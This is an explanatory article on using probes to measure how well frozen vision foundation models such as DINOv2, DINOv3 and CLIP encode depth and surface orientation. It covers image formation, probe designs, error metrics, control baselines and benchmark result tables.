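# Probing visual foundation models for depth, geometry, lighting and material

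## How scenes make images, and what vision models learn from them

A visual foundation model is a large neural network trained once on a broad collection of images or video, then reused for many tasks, such as sorting photographs, outlining objects or guiding robots. Most of these models learn from flat pictures, with no record of how far away anything was. Yet their internal activity holds information about distance that a small add-on network can read. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) left the weights of a range of these models unchanged and trained a small network on each to predict the distance of every pixel. The depth maps from Meta's DINOv2 were accurate down to a cow's ear and the legs of a chair, while those from OpenAI's CLIP were blurry and inaccurate.

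The add-on network is called a probe. The activations it reads are called frozen features because training the probe does not change the model. Depth is one of several scene factors, which are physical properties that help produce an image. The others that matter here are surface orientation, lighting, material and camera position.

The result is unsurprising in one sense, because people routinely judge distance from photographs, so the pixels must contain the information they need. Features that a network computes from those pixels cannot contain more information about the scene than the pixels do, but training can make that information easier to extract. It is puzzling that training for some other purpose made it so much easier, because a good deal of information about the scene is lost when an image is formed.

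### From scene to image

Put a pinhole at the origin and point the camera along the Z axis. A scene point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead sends a single ray through the hole to an image plane at distance f, the focal length. The ray makes two triangles of the same shape, one out in the scene with sides X and Z and one inside the camera with sides x and f. Their sides share a ratio, x/f = X/Z, which gives the position of the point in the image:

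x = fX/Z

The same rule holds for height, y = fY/Z. *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective*, a draft textbook chapter from MIT, derives most of what people know as perspective from this division by Z. Doubling an object's depth halves the width and height of its image, and railway tracks converge in the distance. Straight lines stay straight, but the projection does not preserve lengths or angles.

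An image does not record depth either. A person 1.8 metres tall, standing 6 metres from a camera with a 50-millimetre focal length, makes an image 15 millimetres high. So does a giant of 3.6 metres at 12 metres. Film-makers exploit this in forced-perspective shots, such as those in *The Lord of the Rings* that make hobbits look small beside Gandalf. More generally, if every length in a scene grows by the same factor, including the distance to the camera, the factor cancels at every pixel and the photograph stays the same. Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014) made an early attempt to train a deep network to predict depth from one image. In *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*, they called the task inherently ambiguous and named overall scale as a large source of the uncertainty. To help address this, they used an error measure that ignores scale and scores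 only how the depths relate to one another.

The ambiguity goes beyond scale, because each point in the scene could also move along its own line of sight, independently of the rest, and land on the same pixel. Adelson and Pentland (1996), in *The perception of shading and reflectance*, suggest picturing the corners of a line drawing as beads on rods that run away from the viewer, with elastic strings for the lines between them. Any bead can move nearer or farther without changing how the drawing looks from the front, so the same drawing could show a flat sheet, a folded one or a jagged shape.

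Brightness has a formula of its own. For a matte surface under a single distant light,

brightness = albedo × (N · L)

Albedo is the share of incoming light that the surface reflects. N is the surface normal, the unit vector perpendicular to the surface at that point, and L is the unit vector pointing towards the light. Their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for a surface that directly faces the light, 0.5 for one tilted 60 degrees away, and 0 for one edge-on. Adelson and Pentland include a further factor for the strength of the light, which the short form sets to 1. The formula leaves out cast shadows, and it fails for glossy surfaces such as varnished wood, which have highlights that shift as the viewer moves.

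A camera records only the product of a surface's albedo and the light reaching it. A dark surface with albedo 0.2 under a light of strength 4 has a brightness of 0.8, and so does a pale surface with albedo 0.8 under a light of strength 1. Tilting a surface also changes its brightness, so the pale surface turned 60 degrees from the light is as bright as a surface half as reflective that faces the same light. People can still mostly judge how reflective a surface is. Adelson observes in *Lightness Perception and Lightness Illusions* that a grey surface in sunlight can be much brighter than the same surface in shade and still look grey.

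Many different scenes can produce the same picture, as Adelson and Pentland illustrate with a story about a theatre workshop. A customer wants a stage set that will look, from the front, like a particular pattern of nine grey parallelograms. The painter offers to paint all nine on a flat sheet, for $193. The lighting designer would aim nine specially cut spotlights at a plain white sheet, for $278. The sheet-metal worker can bend unpainted metal so that shading alone produces the greys, provided that the audience sits in exactly the right spot, for $155. A supervisor then proposes a few painted strips on a sheet folded into a zigzag, for $47, and this is the scene that people see when they look at the pattern. Adelson and Pentland admit that they picked the prices to make the story come out right, but their conclusion does not depend on them. Nothing can undo the multiplication of paint and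 light, so any system that separates the two has to assume something about which scenes are likely. Kersten (1997), in *Inverse 3-D graphics*, makes the same point by comparing image formation to an encryption that, in general, has no inverse.

A network that estimates depth well from one photograph must rely on regularities. Floors usually fill the bottom of the frame, adults are usually between one and a half and two metres tall, and daylight comes from above. A billion photographs contain many examples of these patterns. Forced-perspective shots violate them, so a good depth score doesn't establish what the network has learned.

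### What each kind of model learns to do

Most of these models are vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and turn each patch into a long list of numbers. In the largest version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, patches are 16 pixels on a side, so a training crop of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 256 patches with 4,096 numbers each. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) stacks 40 layers, or blocks, on top of this grid. Each layer revises every patch's list using the lists of the other patches, so the numbers for a patch of blank wall can depend on the room around it. One extra list belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. The numbers at any layer are that layer's features. A depth probe mostly needs the patch features, because it has to estimate depth at each place in the image.

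The families differ in the task that shapes these numbers. DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn by self-distillation, which uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. DINOv3's training takes two large crops and eight small ones from each photograph, and adjusts the student so that its output for a small crop matches the teacher's output for a large one. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. A second objective, already used in DINOv2, trains the student to predict the teacher's features for patches hidden from the student. Training uses no captions or depth measurements. The core of DINOv3's data is 1,689 million images, selected automatically from about 17 billion public Instagram pictures.

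It is unclear why self-distillation should produce depth. Matching a close-up of a dog's ear to a view of the whole dog seems to require knowledge of dogs rather than of depth, and El Banani and colleagues say they find the method's strong result surprising. More training also doesn't always improve patch features. Siméoni and colleagues found that their model kept getting better at naming the subject of a picture as training went on, but its ability to outline objects began to fall after about 200,000 steps and eventually dropped below its early level. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, measures the similarities between all pairs of patches in an image and pulls the student's similarities towards those from an earlier stage of training. The features themselves can change as long as their similarities stay close to the earlier ones. The phrase "without depth supervision" needs a qualification,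 because the designers could see depth scores while developing the model. They report that a small change to the architecture improved its scores on NYUv2, a standard set of indoor photographs with measured depth, though the model never trained on those measurements.

Masked reconstruction is simpler. A masked autoencoder (MAE) receives an image with many patches missing and learns to fill in their pixels. The task is similar to guessing blanked-out words in a sentence.

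CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with text. One network encodes the image, another encodes the caption, and training raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. CLIP picks the right caption out of a batch, whereas SigLIP classifies each pair separately as a match or a mismatch. Captions describe what is in an image but seldom give an object's distance or orientation, so the task does little to directly train the image network to retain geometry.

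Stable Diffusion generates images by removing noise. During training an encoder compresses a picture into a smaller array, z₀, and the procedure mixes in random noise ε:

z_t = √α_t · z₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The factor α_t falls from close to 1 at early steps t, when the picture is nearly intact, to close to 0 at late steps, when almost only noise remains. The network learns to estimate the noise, guided by a caption. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To read features from a real photograph, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, add noise to it, run the network once and record the activations at a chosen layer. The features therefore depend on both the noise level and the layer, and different scene factors are easiest to read at different settings.

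Video generators extend the same idea to many frames at once, and the pinhole formula suggests why depth would matter to this task. If the camera moves sideways by a distance b, a stationary point at depth Z shifts across the image by fb/Z, so near points move more than far ones. A model must get these shifts right to produce the next frames correctly. A camera that only rotates in place produces no depth-dependent shifts. Because the model isn't given b, overall scale stays undetermined even in video.

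Model families differ in more than their training task, so comparisons between them need some care. In El Banani and colleagues' main comparison, DINO and MAE had trained on ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million images, DINOv2 on 142 million images, and CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. They chose networks of similar size where they could, but much of the data is private, and no one outside the companies that hold it can retrain the models on equal terms. A gap between DINOv2 and MAE could come from the training objective or from the hundredfold difference in data.

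### Decodable, used, or a scene variable

When people say that a vision model "understands" or is "aware of" depth, they may mean any of three things. Evidence for the weakest claim is often cited to support the strongest.

The weakest claim is that depth is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it better from the model's features than from a baseline such as an untrained network or the pixel's position in the frame. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of inferring rain from open umbrellas to show the limits of such knowledge, since closing the umbrellas does not stop the rain. Umbrellas correlate with rain, so they usually predict it, but they mislead on a hot day when people carry parasols. El Banani and colleagues suspect that CLIP and MAE features rely on similar correlates of depth and capture little beyond rough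 rules such as "floor pixels are close".

A stronger claim is that the model uses the factor. Even an accurate probe can't establish this, because it only shows that the factor can be read from the model's activations. Similarly, anyone can read the time from an oven's clock, but the clock may have no effect on how the oven cooks. To find out, one could set the clock forward an hour and see whether the oven switches on at a different time. The equivalent test for a network is an intervention, which means editing its internal activations and observing whether its output changes.

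The strongest claim is that the factor behaves as a scene variable, so that changing the internal quantity changes the output as changing the physical factor would, without affecting unrelated things. In an architect's 3D program, for example, dragging the sun from noon to evening lengthens all the shadows together and brightens the west wall, while the paint keeps its colour. A photo app's "golden hour" filter also makes a picture look like evening, and the app does use that setting, but the shadows stay where they were at noon.

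Zhan and colleagues' work shows how easily the three are confused. Their title refers to physical understanding, and they open with a picture in which Stable Diffusion fills in a blanked-out region of a photograph, including a shadow that falls in the right direction. They then measure decodability, testing whether a linear classifier can answer questions about pairs of regions, such as whether one is the shadow of the other. The filled-in shadow hints at more than decodability, because the model's own output agrees with the light. But it does not show which internal quantity produced the shadow, and the model might have continued the slant of nearby shadows without representing a light source. Zhan and colleagues offer the picture only as an illustration.

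These distinctions matter for causal representation learning, which tries to build models whose internal variables match the causes of the data. Schölkopf and colleagues write an image as X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where the S's are causal variables, such as the positions of objects or the direction of the light, and G is the unknown process that mixes them into pixels. The task is to recover the S's, and the relations among them, from X alone or with modest help. Whether this is possible even in principle is the problem of identifiability. Moving a lamp may alter every pixel in the image, but in a good representation it should alter very few of the variables. Some researchers think that large-scale pretraining is already moving towards such representations by a different method. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) presents foundation models as a second attempt at the same goal, and Huh, Cheung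 and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that as networks grow, they are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. Among 78 vision models, they found that the more capable ones agreed more closely about which images are similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider and deeper networks can score as more alike by chance alone. After correcting for this, they found that the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, though agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that agreement may reflect spurious correlations. For example, two models that both judge depth by relying on "floor pixels are close" would agree closely, but neither would need to contain a variable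 for distance.

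## How a probe reads a frozen model, and what its score shows

To test whether depth can be decoded from DINOv2, a researcher needs photographs with a known distance at every pixel, such as those in NYUv2, whose depths come from a Kinect camera. The researcher trains a probe to predict these distances from DINOv2's features on some of the photographs, then tests it on the rest. The resulting score, such as an error of 40 centimetres, means little until one knows what kind of probe produced it and how well the same probe would have done without the trained features.

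### From labelled images to a test score

Researchers divide the labelled images into training, validation and test sets. They fit the probe's weights on the training set, then use the validation set to choose which layer to read and how heavily to penalise large weights (regularisation) so that the probe doesn't fit quirks of the training images. They compute the final score on the test set, which ideally nobody looks at before then.

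Zhan and colleagues used 400 training images, 100 validation images and up to 1,000 test images for each scene factor. For Stable Diffusion, they searched over eight layers, noise level and regularisation strength. The same layer worked best for every factor, but the best noise setting ranged from step 20 for materials to step 360 for judging whether two regions lie on the same plane. In DINOv2, layer 23 of 40 worked best for materials, and the last layer worked best for telling whether one object rests on another. A poor score at one layer therefore doesn't show that the network lacks that factor.

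Choosing the layer with the highest score tends to inflate the reported result, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. Shkolnikov (2026) probed fourteen models for the angles of finger joints in photographs of hands, and first picked each model's layer by its score on held-out images. Shkolnikov then checked the result with nested cross-validation, repeating the selection ten times with a different tenth of the images set aside for scoring. The scores of the five leading models changed by at most 0.006, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but DINOv2's fell from 0.523 to 0.494.

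A probe can also score well by matching the kitchen if frames of the same kitchen appear in both the training and test sets. Zhan and colleagues took their training and validation images from different scenes in the two indoor datasets, and Shkolnikov trained head-pose probes on 16 people and tested them on four others.

### Three probe designs

The simplest design reads one patch at a time. If h_p is the list of numbers at patch p, the estimated depth there is

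d̂_p = w · h_p + b

where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Training picks the w and b that minimise

Σ_p (d_p − w · h_p − b)² + α‖w‖²

Here d_p is the true depth and α sets the strength of regularisation. This method is called ridge regression. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, applied a linear probe of this form to a vision transformer trained only to classify images. The network represents each patch with 768 numbers, so the probe had 769 parameters.

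For a property of the whole picture, the probe can average the T patches first and read the average:

h̄ = (1/T) Σ_p h_p,  ŷ = W h̄ + b

Shkolnikov's probes for finger joints have this form, with about 6,000 parameters. Averaging discards each feature's position, and a small face in a large picture contributes little to the average. When Shkolnikov let the probe learn which patches to weight most, DINOv2's score for head pose rose from 0.53 to 0.89. The features already contained the information, but the plain average had diluted it.

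A second design compares two regions of one image. Zhan and colleagues average the features inside each region to get v_A and v_B, then train a linear classifier on the difference:

s = w · (v_A − v_B) + b, for depth and support

s = w · |v_A − v_B| + b, for planes, materials, shadows and occlusion

The answer is yes if s is above a threshold. In the depth version, w · v acts as a distance score for each region, and the classifier compares the two scores to decide which region is farther away. It doesn't have to estimate distances in metres. Zhan and colleagues excluded pairs at similar distances by requiring one region to be, on average, at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. The absolute value is used for questions such as "are these made of the same material?", where swapping A and B must not change the answer. It also makes this probe not strictly linear in the features.

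The dense probe estimates a value at every pixel. El Banani and colleagues take features from three depths in the network, F₁, F₂ and F₃, and feed them to a small convolutional network g, which mixes information across layers and between neighbouring places. At each pixel u, g produces 256 scores, one for each of 256 equal slices of the range from 0 to 10 metres. A standard function, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities p_k(u), and the estimate is the average of the slices' midpoints c_k, weighted by probability:

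d̂(u) = Σ_k p_k(u) · c_k

If the probe splits its probability evenly between the depth slices at 2 and 3 metres, it predicts 2.5 metres. For surface orientation, the same network outputs the three components of the normal and a fourth number for its uncertainty, which reduces the penalty for errors where the surface is ambiguous. Linear probes can also use slices, and *Beyond Semantics* (2026) uses 256 of them to read depth from CLIP. Each slice's score is a weighted sum of features, but the softmax makes the final depth a nonlinear function of those features.

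### What the scores measure

Root-mean-square error, or RMSE, is the most common measure of depth error:

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ_i (d̂_i − d_i)²]

The δ1 accuracy is the share of pixels at which the predicted and true depths differ by a ratio of less than 1.25, whichever of the two is larger:

max(d̂/d, d/d̂) < 1.25

δ1 and RMSE treat distant surfaces differently. Suppose a probe predicts 2.4 metres for a pixel on a chair 2 metres away, and 9.6 metres for a pixel on a wall 8 metres away. Both ratios are 1.2, so both pixels count as correct under δ1. But the errors are 0.4 and 1.6 metres, so the wall pixel adds sixteen times as much as the chair pixel to the sum of squared errors in the RMSE. Units can also differ within one study. For photographs of single objects, El Banani and colleagues rescale depth so that the nearest point is 0 and the farthest is 1, because probes trained on metres tended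 to predict the object's average distance and none of its shape. An RMSE of 0.1 on those objects means a tenth of the object's depth range, not 10 centimetres.

For surface normals the error is the angle between the predicted and true directions, arccos(n̂ · n). Researchers usually give its root mean square and the share of pixels within 11.25, 22.5 and 30 degrees. For yes-or-no questions, Zhan and colleagues use ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1, which they write as 50 and 100. A further measure, R², compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average d̄:

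R² = 1 − Σ_i (d_i − d̂_i)² / Σ_i (d_i − d̄)²

An R² of 0.6 means the probe accounts for 60% of the variance in the property it predicts. On test data, R² can fall below zero if the probe is less accurate than always predicting the average value.

Scores on different tasks are hard to compare, even when both tasks concern depth. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scored 99.2 on Zhan and colleagues' region pairs, but CLIP's pixel-by-pixel depth maps were among the worst in El Banani and colleagues' study. The models differ in size and training data, but the more likely explanation is that picking the farther of two well-separated regions is much easier than tracing a chair leg in a depth map.

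### Whether the probe should be linear

Researchers usually test self-supervised models with linear probes, but El Banani and colleagues question whether that makes sense for geometry. They argue that linear probes suit categories because a good representation should let a flat boundary separate dogs from cats, but they see no clear reason why a network should encode distance as a weighted sum of its features. A network might, for example, store the inverse of depth, 1/Z, which is the scaling factor in the pinhole formula. Depth can be recovered exactly from 1/Z, yet a linear probe trained to predict Z would make errors. The information may also be spread over several layers, which a probe of one layer would miss. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that in language research, probes for the grammatical structure of sentences already need squared terms.

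A strong probe may compute the answer itself. In the extreme case, the "features" are raw pixels and the probe is a complete depth-estimation network. It would score very well, but we would learn nothing about any pretrained model from its score. A probe of unlimited power would always do at least as well on the pixels as on features computed from them. A probing experiment can measure how much more computation is needed to get the answer from the features.

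Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to test how much a probe can do by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model, with probes that give each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of these labels at random, so "cat" might get label 37 wherever it appeared. Because the assignments are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the label for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

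| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On real labels the three are practically tied. But the 1,000-unit probe also learned nearly all the arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about grammar in ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced the probe's accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. ELMo's first layer beat its second on accuracy, 97.2 to 96.6, but the second had the higher selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be more accurate because word identity is easier to read there.

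Selectivity assumes that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this, because features that make each word easy to identify also make random labels easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the features. This count reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort of extracting the labels, so a more complex probe scores better only if its accuracy makes up for the added complexity.

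*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed this debate and found no single right probe. Researchers can argue for the strongest available probe if they want to estimate all the information in the features, but they should account for the probe's complexity if they care how easily that information can be extracted. Several studies found that simple and complex probes rank models in the same order, although ranking by selectivity can reverse it. Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about a representation's quality are hard to support, and that relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted are easier to support.

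El Banani and colleagues compared models by giving each one the same probe. The probe produced poor depth maps from CLIP, so it alone cannot account for the fine detail in DINOv2's depth maps. It could still have worked out much of the geometry itself. If DINOv2's features mark the outlines of objects more sharply than CLIP's do, a convolutional probe could infer depth from those outlines, and its score would not show whether the features contained depth directly.

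Later experiments have not settled how complex a probe should be. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) returns to a single linear layer for depth, so that differences in score reflect the features. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes raised accuracy but led to the same conclusions. Sanghavi's nonlinear probe had 257 times as many parameters as the linear one but did slightly worse on test images, with an average error of 0.92 metres against 0.875. Sanghavi takes this as evidence that depth lies along a single direction in the features. But with only 675 training images, the larger probe probably overfitted, so it could have missed nonlinear structure in the features. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) reports that DINOv3's features gave larger errors for more intense cases on the TC-Bench benchmark, and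 that using a two-layer network or a small transformer as the probe did not remove the problem.

### Control baselines

Even a linear probe is less of a safeguard than it seems, because it can succeed on an untrained network whose features are rich enough. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) builds on the classical result that a weighted sum of enough random features, each an arbitrary curved function of the scene, can approximate almost any smooth quantity. In the paper's simulation, a probe could read two hidden coordinates from an untrained network about 100 units wide as well as from a trained one.

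This is why an untrained network, with the same architecture as the model under study but random weights, is an important baseline. Kutluozen and colleagues generated cartoon scenes from known values and used ridge regression to read the positions of people and animals from DINOv3. The trained network reached an average R² of 0.88 and the untrained one 0.33. But both probes used the same fixed regularisation penalty, which constrained the untrained features more because they vary less. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the untrained network reached 0.66. Tuning the probe for the trained model alone can easily overstate what training contributed.

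They also ran the regression backwards, predicting the features from the positions. If position were the main factor organising DINOv3's features, it should explain much of their variation. Position explained 18% of the variation in the trained network and 2% in the untrained one. Even a perfect score would fall short of 100%, because the features vary in many more directions than there are position values. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained network reached about 35% of the possible maximum and the untrained one 5%. Training had clearly organised the features around position to some degree, but most of their variation came from other factors. The backward test has its own limitation, since a factor that the network encodes faithfully along a curve also scores low.

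For depth, the most important baseline is position in the frame. Vision transformers add a signal to each patch marking its place in the grid, and in indoor photographs the bottom of the picture tends to be closer to the camera. Sanghavi credits this positional cue for the performance of an untrained transformer, whose linear probe was off by about 1.1 metres on average. The trained network's best figure, 0.875 metres, is only about a fifth lower. A linear probe was off by 1.13 metres when applied before the trained network's first block, where each patch holds little more than a weighted mix of its own pixels plus the position signal.

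A more direct control gives the probe nothing except the position, for instance as the average training depth at each place in the frame. Suppose that this alone reaches an R² of 0.6, and that a probe with both position and features reaches 0.8. Position left 40% of the variance unexplained, and adding the features brought that down to 20%:

(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

If a probe given only position scores 0.6 and a second probe given both position and features scores 0.8, the features explain half of what position left unexplained. This fraction is more informative than the 0.8, which includes much that position already predicts, or the gain of 0.2, which hides that only 0.4 was left to gain. The second probe needs both inputs because the features also carry position. If features alone and position alone each scored 0.6, it would be unclear whether the features contained only position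 or different information that was equally useful.

Random labels can also control for position if the researcher shuffles them only among examples at the same position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. Yet a depth probe that had learned only that floor pixels are close would fail on fully shuffled depths and so appear selective. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, had a similar problem because states early in a chain of reasoning tended to succeed more often than later ones, so it shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. For depth, the equivalent would be to swap values between photographs at the same pixel. This would preserve the link between height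 in the frame and distance, but remove any link to the particular room.

A probe can also be compared with a baseline trained on the raw input. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), which tests whether language models encode geometric constraints, uses classifiers that see only the numerical input, including two nonlinear kinds. It also uses an untrained network and shuffled labels as controls. For images, the equivalent baseline is the same probe trained on pixels. This baseline matters most for the dense design, since a convolutional probe on raw pixels is already a small depth network.

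The two best-known studies of image models use few of these controls. El Banani and colleagues compare trained models with one another, and Zhan and colleagues' only baseline is random guessing, which gives an AUC of 50. A rule such as "the higher region is farther away" would probably do much better on indoor photographs. The weakest of Zhan and colleagues' five models scored 91.8 on depth, which suggests that the depth question is easy. Both studies' rankings of models may well be right, but they don't show how much of each score depends on learned features.

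Probing a video model requires one more control, because the probe might combine the frames by itself. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore also run their probe on features that DINOv2 extracts from each frame separately, so any knowledge of how the frames fit together in space has to come from the probe. They also probe Fast3R, a network trained directly on 3D reconstruction, to show roughly what a good score looks like.

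### Machine-made labels and mismatched models

Some labels come from another neural network instead of a sensor. This is hard to avoid for generated pictures, because the scenes they show don't exist and can't be measured. A common substitute is MiDaS, a network trained on many depth datasets to estimate depth from a single image. The probe's score then measures agreement with MiDaS. If MiDaS treated a painting of a corridor as a real corridor, a probe that made the same mistake would score higher than one that correctly placed the painting flat on the wall.

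Huang and colleagues label real videos with VGGT, a network that reconstructs 3D scenes from several views. They argue, reasonably, that VGGT processes every frame of a clip while the probe gets only four, and they consider its labels much more accurate than those supplied with the datasets. But their probe is a shallow copy of VGGT's design, and it is trained on VGGT's output, with less weight given to places where VGGT's confidence was low. Features that suit VGGT's way of reconstructing a scene may therefore score higher without capturing the real scene any better. Scoring some of the clips against sensor measurements, or repeating the test with labels from an unrelated network, would show whether the ranking depends on VGGT.

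The differences in training data between public models are a separate weakness, especially for DINOv2. According to El Banani and colleagues, its makers used several benchmark datasets, including NYUv2, to select its training images. DINOv2 saw no depth labels, but its training images may resemble the test rooms more than other models' did. Training data can matter a lot even when the method stays fixed. The large version of iBOT, a forerunner of DINOv2, scored 85.1% on δ1 for NYUv2 after training on ImageNet-1k, and 91.1% after training on the larger ImageNet-22k.

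Shkolnikov tried to separate the effects of architecture, training data and training objective by first comparing a vision transformer with a convolutional network, both trained to classify ImageNet-1k. For finger joints, the transformer had an R² of 0.38 and the convolutional network 0.41. Training the convolutional network on the larger ImageNet-22k raised its score to 0.46, so the extra data made more difference than the architecture. The leading models scored about 0.55, and Shkolnikov attributes the remaining gap mainly to their training objectives. However, two of those models, CLIP and DINOv3, had also trained on hundreds of times as many images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

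## Depth and surface orientation from a single image

El Banani and colleagues trained the same dense probe on about 25 publicly released networks. Besides CLIP, SigLIP, Stable Diffusion and the self-supervised encoders, they included MiDaS, which was trained on measured depth, Meta's SAM, which was trained to outline objects, and DeiT III, a transformer trained to classify labelled photographs. Their main comparison uses "base" size transformers (ViT-B), which have about 86 million weights. They had to use a "large" transformer (ViT-L), with about 300 million weights, for MiDaS, and they warn that this probably inflates its results.

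### Rooms and objects

The images of rooms come from NYUv2. The depth probes were trained on 24,231 of its frames, and the probes for surface normals on part of a smaller set of 1,449 photographs. Rules such as "floor pixels are close" help a lot in these pictures. They help less with NAVI, a collection of photographs of 36 objects in many poses, with an accurate 3D model aligned to each photograph. The probes were trained on pictures of each object in one setting and tested on the same objects in new settings. This tests new poses and backgrounds but not new shapes, so a probe could partly succeed by learning the typical shape of each object.

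The table gives δ1 for depth, and for normals the share of pixels where the prediction is within 11.25 degrees of the truth.

| Model | NYUv2 depth (%) | NAVI depth (%) | NYUv2 normals (%) | NAVI normals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 93.4 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 47.6 |
| DeiT III, ViT-B | 86.9 | 59.7 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 82.6 | 51.9 | 58.3 | 40.3 |
| MiDaS, ViT-L | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.6 | 39.9 |
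| MAE, ViT-B | 67.9 | 36.3 | 44.6 | 30.3 |
| CLIP, ViT-B | 52.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 17.0 |

DINOv2 leads in every column. Its depth error on NYUv2 is 0.33 metres, against 0.95 for CLIP. The large version of DINOv2 does slightly better, with a δ1 of 94.8%, but the large version of CLIP does no better than the base one (51.7%). CLIP's normals look blurry but roughly right for rooms and are plainly wrong for objects, as one would expect if the probe had found little in CLIP beyond the usual layout of a room.

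El Banani and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion once per image, with an empty caption and very little added noise. Averaging over several runs is common and might have raised its scores.

MiDaS was trained on depth but still scored well below DINOv2. Part of the reason may be that its training ignored overall scale, which did little to make its features encode depth in metres, as the NYUv2 test requires. On NAVI, where the probes predict depth on a scale from 0 to 1, MiDaS overtakes Stable Diffusion but is still ten points behind DINOv2. The probe also replaces the decoder MiDaS normally uses to turn features into depth, and those features may suit that decoder better than a small probe trained from scratch.

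### Why depth errors and orientation errors differ

Networks that do well on one of these four tests tend to do well on the others. The correlation across networks is above 0.82 for every pair of tests, and El Banani and colleagues suggest that the tests measure a single ability. However, DINOv2's errors in depth and surface normals on NYUv2 are only weakly correlated, at 0.37 across images and 0.13 across pixels. They attribute this to depth and orientation depending on different visual cues.

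That may be true, but simple geometry would produce much of the same pattern. If a probe overestimates every distance in a room by 20%, the predicted room is an enlarged copy of the real one, so all the depths are wrong but all the normals are right. If the predicted surface of a flat wall instead bulges one centimetre in and out every ten centimetres, no depth is off by more than a centimetre, but the normals tilt by up to 32 degrees. Errors in depth and orientation could therefore be weakly correlated even if both probes read the same internal description of the room, so the low correlations don't show that DINOv2 stores depth and orientation separately.

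The high correlation across networks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because depth and normal scores could both depend on the general quality of a network's features. Five image-text transformers score at or near the bottom on most of the tests, and a group of extreme cases like this tends to raise a correlation.

There are exceptions, such as DeiT III, which comes second in the table on NYUv2 depth but scores below MAE on NYUv2 normals. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on the same kind of labels, scored 80.2% on NYUv2 depth but only 25.8% on normals, which is worse than CLIP. Such cases are hard to interpret. One version of iBOT scored 40.7% on NAVI normals, while another, trained on more images, scored 22.8% despite nearly equal depth scores. The lower score seems more likely to come from a probe that happened to train badly than from a real loss of information.

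*Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Marks and Cheng, 2024) later reused El Banani and colleagues' set-up on several of the same networks. On NYUv2 depth, its scores were one to three points lower. On NAVI depth, DINO scored 47.8%, down from 56.6% in the earlier study, and MAE scored 26.8%, down from 36.3%. iBOT, DINO and MAE kept the same order on both datasets. A gap of 20 points between two models is probably real, but a gap of five points on NAVI between scores from different papers could easily come from differences in set-up.

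### Linear probes on newer encoders

All the scores so far come from a dense probe, which could be computing some of the geometry itself. Siméoni and colleagues used a much weaker readout, a single linear layer trained on the normalised patch features from each model's last layer. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for NYUv2 and KITTI. KITTI contains street scenes recorded from a car, so the distances, and therefore the errors, are much larger.

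| Encoder | Training | NYUv2 (m) | KITTI (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 7 billion weights | Self-distillation | 0.309 | 2.346 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | Imitates DINOv2, CLIP, SAM and others | 0.340 | 2.918 |
| PEspatial | PEcore, then imitates SAM 2 | 0.362 | 3.082 |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion weights | Self-distillation | 0.372 | 2.624 |
| Franca | Self-supervised, public data only | 0.445 | 3.140 |
| Web-DINO, 7 billion weights | Self-distillation, uncurated data | 0.466 | 3.158 |
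| SigLIP 2 | Image-text matching | 0.494 | 3.273 |
| PEcore | Image-text matching | 0.590 | 4.119 |

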